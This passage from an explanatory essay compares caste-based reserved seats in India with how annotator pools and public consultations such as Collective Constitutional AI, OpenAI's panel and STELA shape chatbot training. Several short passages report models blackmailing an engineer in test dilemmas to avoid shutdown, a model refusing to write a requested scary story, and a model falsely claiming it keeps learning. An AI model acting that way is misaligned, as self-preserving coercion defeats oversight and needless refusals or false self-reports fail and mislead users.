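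When SCs' share of the seats rose by one percentage point, the share of state government jobs reserved for SCs and STs rose by about half a point. Spending on welfare programmes for SCs did not change detectably. STs had the opposite experience. A one-point rise in their share of seats raised the share of state spending that went to tribal welfare by about one point, but had no effect on reserved jobs. (Owens and colleagues give the estimates in the version published in 2003 as 0.6 for jobs and 0.8 for tribal welfare.)

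Total spending stayed the same, and each additional percentage point of seats reserved for either group reduced education's share of the budget by almost 0.4 percentage points. SC and ST children also go to school, so some members of each group may have lost from the change. Pande did not have a measure of what SC and ST voters wanted, so the study is better evidence of responsiveness than of congruence.

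According to Pande, the two groups got different benefits because SCs are better educated than STs, while STs live closer together. More SCs can therefore take reserved government jobs, and a housing scheme in one place can benefit many STs. This explanation fits the results, but Pande didn't test it separately.

Unlike annotators, these minority legislators could act as a bloc. Pande cites one occasion between 1967 and 1972 when SC and ST members of the national parliament voted together and defeated the governing Congress party on an amendment about safeguards for their groups.

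### Poverty and the concentration of tribal voters

*The Redistributive Effects of Political Reservation for Minorities* (Chin and Prakash, 2010) used Pande's method to study poverty up to 2000. It estimates that raising STs' share of seats by one percentage point cut a state's rural poverty rate by 1.2 points. More SC seats had no detectable effect on poverty. This is consistent with Pande's results, since welfare programmes mainly reach the poor, while reserved jobs are also open to better-off members of a group.

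The estimate for tribal seats seems very large. It implies that in a state with 200 legislators and 30 million rural people, reserving two more seats (one percentage point) would have lifted 360,000 rural people out of poverty. The estimate also depends on only a few changes in the number of reserved seats, because the government stopped revising that number after the 1970s. Tribal seats may well have reduced poverty, but the true effect could be much smaller.

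A common explanation for the difference between the groups is that ST voters are more geographically concentrated. This could matter because a legislator can easily direct money to people who live together, and because STs can vote her out if she neglects them in places where they are a majority.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Chin and Prakash considered tribal peoples' geographic isolation, divisions among castes, and support for the Congress party as possible reasons for the difference. They single out caste divisions as having some support, since SC seats seemed to reduce poverty less where the population was split among more castes. A more direct test of accountability would compare seats reserved for STs where STs are a majority with those where they aren't. If accountability to tribal voters matters, STs should benefit more from the seats where they are a majority.

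### Thirty years without a visible difference

*Development from Representation?* (Jensenius, 2015) examines what SC legislators do for their own constituencies, which policies made by a whole assembly don't show. The study used data from more than 3,100 constituencies in 15 states. It matched reserved constituencies with unreserved ones that had been similar in 1971, including in their proportion of SCs, and compared them again in 2001.

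Jensenius found no detectable difference in overall development between reserved and unreserved constituencies after 30 years. The gaps in literacy and employment between Scheduled Castes and other people were also no smaller in reserved constituencies.

These results are precise enough to rule out all but small effects on some outcomes. Owens and colleagues reprint the estimates, which put literacy 0.18 percentage points lower in reserved constituencies, with a margin of error from about 0.8 points lower to 0.5 points higher. The estimated effect on the literacy gap between SCs and others was almost exactly zero, with a margin of 0.4 points either way. An SC legislator therefore did very little to raise or lower literacy in the constituency, which also counts against the complaint that SC politicians are too weak or inexperienced to do the job.

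To explain the lack of an effect, Jensenius drew on more than 100 interviews with politicians, civil servants, activists and voters. Some SC politicians may have wanted to do more for SCs, but they needed their party to nominate them again and people of other castes to vote for them.

If that is right, SC legislators should do more for SCs where SCs are a larger share of voters. Jensenius found no effect whatever the SC share of the population, which seems to count against the explanation. But SCs were a minority in practically all of these constituencies, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if they could win an election on their own.

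Another possibility is that individual legislators have little influence on development, whatever their caste, but two studies that Owens and colleagues discuss suggest that legislators can affect their constituencies, at least in some ways. Both used satellite measurements of light at night to estimate economic growth, and compared constituencies where different kinds of candidate had narrowly won. Prakash and colleagues (2019) found that growth was much slower under legislators who faced criminal charges, and Baskaran and colleagues (2024) found that it was faster under women.

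### Private schools after a national law

Owens and colleagues extended the comparison to 2011. By then, state legislators had their own funds for local projects such as roads and streetlights. The study used a regression discontinuity, comparing places on either side of a cut-off, as Bagues and Campa did in Spain. In Ropar, the reserved constituency was 28.9% SC and the next highest was 25.7%, so the cut-off was halfway between them, at 27.3%.

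Constituencies with SC legislators did not differ significantly from others in 2001 or 2011 on any measure the researchers had, including literacy, electricity, paved roads and poverty. The funds do not seem to have helped SC legislators do more for their constituencies than other legislators did.

The results for schools were different. A national law that took effect in 2010 made primary education compulsory and required private schools to reserve a quarter of their primary places for disadvantaged children. In the paper's detailed results, the share of all children aged 6 to 10 enrolled in private primary schools between 2010 and 2017 was 2.9 percentage points higher in reserved constituencies, and the share of SC children was 2.1 points higher. The paper's introduction gives smaller figures for the same effects, 1.6 and 0.8 points.

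Even the smaller figures may be too high, because private enrolment was already higher in the constituencies that would later be reserved in 2005, before the new seats or the law existed. The difference was 2.0 points for all children and 0.7 points for SC children. Neither difference was statistically significant, but subtracting them from the later ones leaves about 1 point for all children and 1.4 points for SC children. Total primary enrolment was already 5.0 points higher in 2005, more than the later difference of 4.2 points that the researchers attribute to reservation.

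Legislators in the reserved seats were also about 8 percentage points more likely to be women, and Owens and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effects of sex and caste. But sex was probably not the main reason. If women legislators accounted for the whole rise of 2.1 points among SC children, each would have had to raise SC enrolment in her constituency by about 26 points (2.1/0.08), when on average only 14% of SC children were in private primary schools. The legislators were also about three years younger, which could have mattered too.

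SC legislators may be able to do more for SCs when a national law already supports them. A legislator who asks a school to obey the law may offend fewer voters than one who asks for a special favour. But Owens and colleagues did not measure how these legislators would have affected schools without the law. The share of first-year pupils who entered private schools under the law was only 1.2 percentage points higher in reserved constituencies, and Owens and colleagues attribute most of the growth in disadvantaged children's private schooling to cheap new schools.

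### Village councils

Village councils also reserve headships for SCs and STs, and several early studies, summarised by Chin and Prakash, found that these heads helped their own groups. In three southern states, Besley, Pande, Rahman and Rao (2004) found that SC and ST households were more likely to get a toilet, an electricity connection or a private water supply from the government when the head was from an SC or ST. In West Bengal, Bardhan, Mookherjee and Parra Torrado found that villages with an SC or ST head received more benefits overall. Within those villages, some benefits from employment programmes shifted from other landless households to landless SC and ST households.

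Dunning and Nilekani (2013), in *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization*, found much weaker effects in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar. They compared councils that had almost the same chance of getting a reserved headship and surveyed villagers, councillors and officials. According to Kopas's summary in *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?*, the share of villagers from disadvantaged castes who got a job through the national employment scheme was 3.4 percentage points higher with a reserved headship, but the difference was not statistically significant.

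Dunning and Nilekani argue that party loyalty cuts across caste. Belonging to the council head's party seemed to raise a villager's chance of getting a job or benefit by as much as 30%. The researchers also read villagers a campaign speech by an invented candidate, varying the candidate's caste and party at random. A shared party raised villagers' likelihood of voting for the candidate more than a shared caste did. Villagers expected about as much help from a candidate of their own party as from one of their own caste.

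The largest village study, *Does Political Affirmative Action Work, and for Whom?* (Gulzar, Haas and Pasquale, 2020), used data on 217,000 villages to compare those on either side of the borders of Scheduled Areas. Since 2000, a law has required that STs hold every council chair and at least half of the council seats in these areas. STs got 24% more days of work from the national employment scheme inside the areas than outside. People who were neither SC nor ST got 12.5% fewer, and SCs got about the same. The scheme performed no worse overall inside the areas, and villages there also had better road connections.

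The two studies' results may be compatible. If the uncertainty figures that Kopas gives are standard errors, Dunning and Nilekani's estimate for jobs is consistent with anything from a decrease of about 4 percentage points to an increase of about 11. Suppose 20% of villagers from disadvantaged groups would normally get work from the scheme. The 24% increase that Gulzar and colleagues found would raise that share to about 25%, and a rise of 5 points is well within the range. Dunning and Nilekani's study therefore can't rule out an effect that large.

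The quotas also differ in duration and scope. Most village reservations rotate, so a village head often can't stand again for the same post and has little reason to build support among her own group. In Scheduled Areas, the reservation is permanent and covers half the council seats as well as the post of head.

Gulzar and colleagues also found that the quota helped STs most where they were a relatively small share of the population. This weakens the idea that tribal seats work because tribal voters are concentrated. The researchers suggest that where STs were few, they had little bargaining power before the quota, so it gave them more. An ST majority could have elected its own leaders without a quota. Concentrated voters may still help a state legislator who has to win a whole constituency, but they don't seem necessary for a quota to work in a village council.

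### Do the gains last?

Ahmed studied the new state constituency boundaries of 2008, which moved many villages into SC seats and others out of them. In villages that entered an SC seat, SCs' share of school pupils rose by 1.1 percentage points, from an average of 22%, compared with villages that had never been in one. The rise was 0.7 points after allowing for different trends in each state. These villages also gained about one SC-owned firm each, from an average of five. The effect on pupils was larger where SCs made up less of the population, similar to what Gulzar and colleagues found for tribal quotas.

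Ahmed concludes that the gains last, because villages that left an SC seat showed no clear decline. For schools, the change in SCs' share of pupils was close to zero. But one would expect the same result if the old reservation had never raised SC enrolment in those villages, so a researcher would first have to show that it had.

The figures for firms are less encouraging, because some of the new businesses may depend on having an SC legislator. Villages that entered an SC seat gained 1.08 SC-owned firms, and villages that left one lost about as many (1.11). The loss is less certain than the gain and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

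### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Pande | States with different shares of reserved seats | SC seats bring more reserved jobs, and ST seats more tribal welfare spending |
| Chin and Prakash | States with different shares of reserved seats | ST seats reduce poverty, and SC seats have no clear effect |
| Jensenius | Matched constituencies, 1971 to 2001 | SC seats have no detectable effect |
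| Owens and colleagues | Constituencies on either side of the cut-off | SC seats have no effect on development by 2011, but may raise private schooling |
| Dunning and Nilekani | Village councils with and without a reserved headship | Weak effects for SCs and STs |
| Gulzar and colleagues | Villages on either side of a border | STs get 24% more days of work |
| Ahmed | Villages before and after they entered an SC seat | More SC pupils and SC-owned firms |

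A comparison of constituencies can't detect a benefit that SC legislators win for the whole state. Suppose they persuade the assembly to reserve another 1,000 government jobs for SCs, and the jobs are divided equally among the state's 200 constituencies. SCs in each constituency get five, whether its seat is reserved or not. Pande's method would detect the 1,000 jobs, but Jensenius's would find no difference between reserved and unreserved constituencies. SC legislators could therefore have achieved something together even if none of them did anything special for her own constituency.

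The choice of outcome also matters, because the literacy rate covers everyone aged seven or over and so changes slowly when more children go to school. A rise of one percentage point in SCs' share of pupils over a few years would barely affect it. Ahmed also studied a period when the national government was spending heavily on schools, rural roads and electricity, so an SC legislator may have had more resources to direct towards SCs than her predecessors did.

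On the whole, SC seats seem to have changed policies aimed at SCs more than they changed general development. The best evidence of a large effect on the lives of the group with reserved seats comes from Scheduled Areas, where the quota gave STs control of the councils, not just a share of the seats.

### Changing what other people believe

Reserved seats may also affect how people of other castes treat SCs. In research published in 2014, Simon Chauchard surveyed dominant-caste villagers in places with and without a village headship reserved for SCs. Their low opinion of SCs did not improve under an SC head, but they became more likely to think that discrimination was socially unacceptable or illegal, and less inclined to discriminate. According to Jensenius's column, the quotas have also made voters more positive about SC politicians.

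This is partly the benefit Mansbridge expects when a group once shut out of politics holds office, although villagers apparently changed their view of the rules more than their view of SCs. The benefit may also be temporary. Ahmed cites Girard (2018), which found that caste discrimination fell under SC quotas and returned once they ended.

### Legislators with voters and annotators without

Scheduled Caste (SC) legislators and annotators both owe their positions largely to people outside the group they are supposed to represent. Parties nominate SC candidates, and the voters who elect them are mostly non-SC. Developers select annotators. An annotator who wants more work has a reason to please the developer, much as an SC legislator has a reason to please her party.

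If Scheduled Caste legislators did little for Scheduled Castes because they feared losing other voters, annotators don't face the same obstacle, because they aren't elected. An older annotator can reject every cruel joke about old age without worrying about younger people's votes. However, older people can't vote her out if she approves all of those jokes.

Annotators also can't make deals. A party that needs Scheduled Caste legislators' support on its budget may offer them reserved jobs in return, so a minority can win something even under majority rule. Annotators judge each item separately, usually without knowing what the others chose, so a minority that is outvoted on every item about itself gets nothing in exchange for its votes on the rest.

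A developer could borrow Ambedkar's idea and make annotators accountable to their own group. Suppose it wants 20 older annotators and has 60 applicants. It could ask each applicant to choose between the same pairs of outputs, then ask a separate sample of several hundred older people which output in each pair they would prefer to get. It would hire the 20 applicants whose choices, as a group, best match the sample's, including its disagreements. It could repeat the check every few months with new outputs and replace annotators whose choices no longer matched what older people want. Older people would then have some say over who represents them, although the developer would still decide how much those annotators' judgments count.

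## Who writes the rules that annotators follow

Even if older people could choose the annotators who represent them, the developer would still write the instructions, supply the outputs to compare and decide which annotators to keep. Each of these choices can reduce the differences between annotator pools' judgments before anyone aggregates them. Some developers have asked members of the public to help write the rules instead.

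### Asking for an opinion or a ruling

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing annotators. Descriptive annotation, which is unrelated to descriptive representation, asks people what they personally think, so the labels work like survey answers. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply a policy someone else wrote. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

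To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group got different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
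| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa was only 0.20 despite 74% agreement, because one label was applied to most posts. This implies that people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time.

Giving annotators a short definition did not increase their agreement. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance rely on their own views, even when they are told to apply a standard. Annotators applied someone else's views only when they had the detailed guidelines.

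The researchers did not compare demographic groups, but their figures allow a rough guess at how guidelines would affect a gap between groups. The rate at which two people disagree about a yes-or-no label is proportional to the variance of the labels, and that rate fell from 26% to 6%, about a quarter of its original value. If the gap between groups accounts for the same share of the variance under both kinds of instruction, the gap shrinks to about half, the square root of a quarter. This corresponds to an α of about 0.5 in the village-council model. Guidelines that dealt directly with the groups' disagreement could push α much lower.

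Under detailed guidelines, much of a group's influence depends on who writes them. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in this, because people can read a written policy and argue with it. People can do so only if the developer publishes the policy. Facebook's moderators, for example, worked from 300 pages of guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021. The researchers also warn that policy writers may disregard minority views if they leave marginalised people out of the drafting. They still recommend a diverse pool of annotators, since no policy covers every case.

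Chatbot developers have often given annotators short criteria. According to *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, Anthropic researchers chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because the words were simple and memorable. They also said the words seemed to cover most of what they wanted from a model, reasoning the article calls circular. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the same criteria with small changes, such as replacing honesty with truthfulness. Criteria this short resemble the definition in the experiment, so they probably leave annotators much freedom. A developer can still limit that freedom through its choice of whom to hire.

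### Keeping the annotators who agree

If annotators disagree about how to apply a policy, either someone has made a mistake or the policy is unclear. But if the developer asked for their opinions, they may disagree because they believe different things. The labels alone don't show which annotators are careless and which are sincere, so a developer who treats every disagreement as an error will drop both.

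OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Suppose a developer tests candidates on 50 pairs of outputs, ten of which concern old age, and applies that cut-off strictly. One older candidate shares the researchers' standards and agrees with them 80% of the time. Another older candidate agrees just as often on the other 40 pairs but only 20% of the time on the ten about old age. The first has about an 81% chance of passing, and the second has about an 11% chance.

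If half of all older candidates are dissenters, only about 12% of those who pass will be dissenters. The developer can fill its quota for older annotators and still lose most of the disagreement it recruited them for. InstructGPT's cut-off was soft and only one part of the screening, so it probably had a smaller effect than this.

A developer could catch careless annotators without excluding dissenters, for example by showing each annotator some of the same pairs again a week later. Someone who clicks at random will contradict her earlier choices about half the time, while someone with unusual but firm opinions will mostly repeat them.

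### Choosing from the answers on offer

An annotator who passes the test can still choose only from the outputs she is shown. In an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." If the model offers four secular replies, hiring more annotators who are religious won't reveal that some people would like a reply that draws on their faith.

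The researchers tested how often this happens, using 60 everyday prompts and representative samples from five countries. Each participant saw 20 prompts, with four replies to each. Three replies were written to differ in values, and the fourth was an ordinary model's answer. The main comparison used two dimensions that explain much of the variation in worldwide surveys of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with physical and economic security ("survival") to concern with self-expression.

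The 21 models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which values their replies expressed. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than every model.

That comparison probably exaggerates how much people differ. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two dimensions, each of a participant's two scores rests on about seven choices. Even if all participants had the same balanced tastes and picked among the three written replies at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this noise would scatter people's scores in both directions, so it can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

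The researchers also counted how often a set of four replies from one model included each kind of value. On average, only 15% of sets included a reply expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably help. Asking a model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. Replies from one model prompted this way were more useful as training data than ordinary replies from all 21 models.

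These figures make it possible to compare a quota with a change of prompt. Suppose people with traditional values choose a traditional reply whenever they see one, and nobody else does.

| Traditional people in the pool | Sets with a traditional reply | Choices that favour a traditional reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 30% | 60% | 18% |

Adding one instruction to the prompt helps the group more than tripling its number of annotators, and the quota has four times the effect with that instruction.

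### Written principles in place of annotators

A developer can also have a model supply the preferences. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. A model then compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". Its picks become training data about harm, although Anthropic has continued to use human judgments of helpfulness.

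*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) defends this method as more open, because the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than "opaque choices by crowdworkers". But a constitution states how a model is meant to behave, and *C3AI* (2025) points out that earlier research had not examined how far a trained model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company says its staff use it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance (*Our approach to the Model Spec*). In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values and retired much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need to use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Annotators in the hate speech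 experiment filled the gaps in a short definition with their own views, whereas a model working from broad values fills the gaps itself.

Written principles can also apply to situations that annotators never saw. Earlier research had found that models from several companies sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this behavior. A news summary, *How Anthropic aligns its models*, attributes it partly to the human feedback, which came from ordinary chats and did not cover models that use tools to carry out tasks.

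Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour on one test of such dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Anthropic's account of good conduct therefore changed how its models act in situations that the chat annotators had not judged.

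Neither company's account includes an estimate of how much of a model's behaviour comes from written principles and how much from annotators. But a group that wants to influence the judgments that a written document now governs needs a say in what that document contains.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to write a constitution. They recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because their survey company did not track it.

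The researchers also accepted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since earlier trials without this filter had produced a lot of spam. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much easier criterion to meet than reading and discussing AI news, so people interested in AI were probably heavily over-represented.

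Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything that training could not achieve, which left 275.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, but a majority was not enough. An algorithm sorted participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, with roughly two thirds in one and a third in the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

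score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contains. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement, it scores 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60) and fails, although about 83% of all participants support it. The rule therefore stops the larger group from imposing a principle on the smaller one.

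Multiplying the opinion groups' levels of support to score a statement doesn't help the smaller group get a principle that the larger one rejects. If everyone in the smaller group supports a statement and 30% of the larger group does, it scores 0.30. The rule also protects only groups that the algorithm finds in the votes. Suppose disabled people make up a tenth of both opinion groups, and all of them reject a statement that 95% of everyone else supports. Each group's support is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the score is 0.855², or 0.73, so the statement becomes a principle even though every disabled person rejected it.

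### The statements that disappeared

The voting began with 21 statements that the researchers had written as examples. They tagged eight as potentially controversial, and seven of those have no clear counterpart in the finished constitution. These seven include statements that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, correct historical injustices, respect non-Western perspectives and protect free speech. The paper gives a reason for only two of the omissions, which is that neither statement won enough support in both opinion groups. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put personal responsibility above collective welfare.

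At least nine of the researchers' other examples made it into the final principles, either word for word or merged with similar statements from participants. Huang and colleagues doubt that their examples made much difference, because participants voted on so many other statements, but about one in eight of the 75 final principles contains a statement that the researchers wrote. Participants might have proposed the same ideas anyway, since most people would agree, for example, that a chatbot should not endorse torture.

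The researchers also merged similar statements, so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it. Three statements about disability became one principle about choosing the response that is most understanding of disabled people and most accessible to them. Since the researchers gave every principle equal weight, merging reduced the weight of any subject that participants had raised repeatedly. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, contains much repetition, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times.

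A rule that selects for consensus removes most subjects on which demographic make-up could matter. The participants also agreed on a great deal to begin with. On the median statement, one side led the other by 75 percentage points. If men and women differed by 10 points on a statement, a sample with 30% women instead of 50% would shift overall support by only 2 points.

### What the public's constitution changed

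The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping all the other data and settings the same. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with an especially large improvement for disability. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so the study doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

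The disability principle is the best sign that consulting people added something, because it was not among the researchers' examples and Anthropic's constitution has no specific principle on accessibility. Participants, unlike annotators, could raise a neglected subject and let everyone else vote on it. In the paper, the researchers don't say whether the people who raised this one were disabled.

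However, the public's model matched the opinions of every American political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, apparently because it declined political questions more often. Paid raters who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. They slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, although the paper labels this score inconsistently.

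Some of the changes may not be what the participants had in mind. One of their principles favours the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one, but the public's model refused. People who voted against a scary AI may have been thinking of the AI itself, not the fiction it writes. Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes, and the public's model told a user that it was continuously learning and getting smarter, while the other model correctly denied doing so.

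These examples show responsiveness but not congruence, because the researchers did not ask participants which model they preferred. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model follows the public's preferences. They also did not break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect participants' privacy and partly to avoid claiming that anyone spoke for a group.

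### OpenAI's panel

OpenAI's consultation covered more countries but gave participants less control over the wording. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four replies to each, and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. They did not vote on rules, although a similar number of people in earlier pilot studies had reviewed proposed rules as well as replies.

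GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the document, because OpenAI had already trained this model on human preferences, as the company acknowledges. Having the same model rank the replies without seeing the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the document.

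OpenAI's researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company then reviewed internally. Two summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the same results. OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a huge scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed pending more research on safeguards.

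The change OpenAI adopted mostly spelled out an existing permission, while the two it rejected would have let the models do more. OpenAI chose the participants, the prompts and which proposals to accept, so its influence over the result resembles that of the parties that nominate Scheduled Caste legislators. Its objection to tailored political content is still reasonable, because participants judged one reply at a time. Someone who wants help with a letter to her neighbours might well oppose a campaign that sends a different letter to every voter in the country.

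OpenAI did not test whether the panel's makeup mattered. It looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. Recruiting more Kenyans or more people over 65 could therefore have changed the Model Spec only if many other participants shared their views. The company also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) describes community validation of a constitution as a source of legitimacy. Mansbridge expects a similar benefit from a group's presence, even when policy stays the same. OpenAI cautions that people may find its own version hard to understand because models do much of the work.

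### Rules from four focus groups

For *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind researchers designed a consultation around demographic groups. They held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, two each for women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants rated sample conversations with a chatbot, discussed them for 90 minutes and rated them again. Two of the researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said.

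In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked a chatbot about a scholarship. The chatbot replied that the user was no longer underprivileged because they had worked in industry for five years. One participant objected that this could discourage someone from applying to university at all, and others wanted the chatbot to admit what it couldn't know.

The researchers compared the resulting rules with those developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot. The table shows how much of each set fell into four of the researchers' ten categories.

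| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30% | 38% | 73% | 11% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
| Helpfulness | 5% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
| Factual accuracy | 2% | 8% | 7% | 11% |

The choice of conversations may explain part of the difference. The researchers left out obviously toxic replies, partly to spare the participants. People who saw no blatant insults had less reason to propose rules against them, so the low figure for avoiding harm doesn't show that they cared less about it.

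The four groups differed much less from one another than from the developers. Southeast Asian participants produced eight rules about helpfulness and women produced two, but each group's list had only 21 to 30 entries. If the groups had the same priorities, a chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from an even pattern, would give about 21. The published figures give about 11, so there is no sign that the groups emphasised different categories. Rules that came up in several groups count towards each, which makes the lists look more alike.

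Some rules did depend on who took part. Latino participants wanted the chatbot to avoid calling undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens". African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour, and Southeast Asian participants did not want it to denigrate a group's customs. Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the rules, so the project can't show whether any of them would have changed a chatbot's replies.

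### Who was asked, or that anyone was asked

None of the three projects repeated its process with a panel of a different make-up, but comparing the projects gives a partial answer. Huang and colleagues consulted a broad sample of Americans, while Bergman and colleagues sought out historically marginalised groups. Both sets of participants wanted more impartiality and factual accuracy than was in Anthropic's constitution. The most likely explanation for this agreement is that people outside the company want different things from people inside it, whatever their sex or race.

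Demographic make-up seems to matter more for specific rules, such as which words insult a group. A consensus vote among 1,000 people could easily miss such a rule, since most participants wouldn't know the word was a problem. Small focus groups can find these rules, and a larger panel can then decide on them. But the panel would have to hear the group's reasons before voting, or it might reject a rule it didn't understand.

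*Collective Constitutional AI* could test the effect of its panel's demographic make-up without training another model. It could recalculate the scores using only the votes of people under 40, for example, and count how many of the 75 principles still pass. If nearly all do, matching the sample to the population by age added little to the vote. The recalculation would not reveal which statements a panel of people under 40 would never have proposed, so the paper would also need to check who submitted the principles that passed.

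A stronger test would be to rerun STELA's focus groups with White men, using the same conversations. If they produced nearly the same rules about impartiality and evidence, the original participants' history of marginalisation would have had little influence on those rules. The rules that only the original groups proposed would be the best candidates for what their presence added.

Communities can also help decide what counts as a good answer when a finished model is tested. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) builds on STELA and similar work to create tests for health chatbots. Community members and medical experts jointly chose the categories and made the judgments. Such a test could show whether a community likes the answers of a model trained on its own rules.
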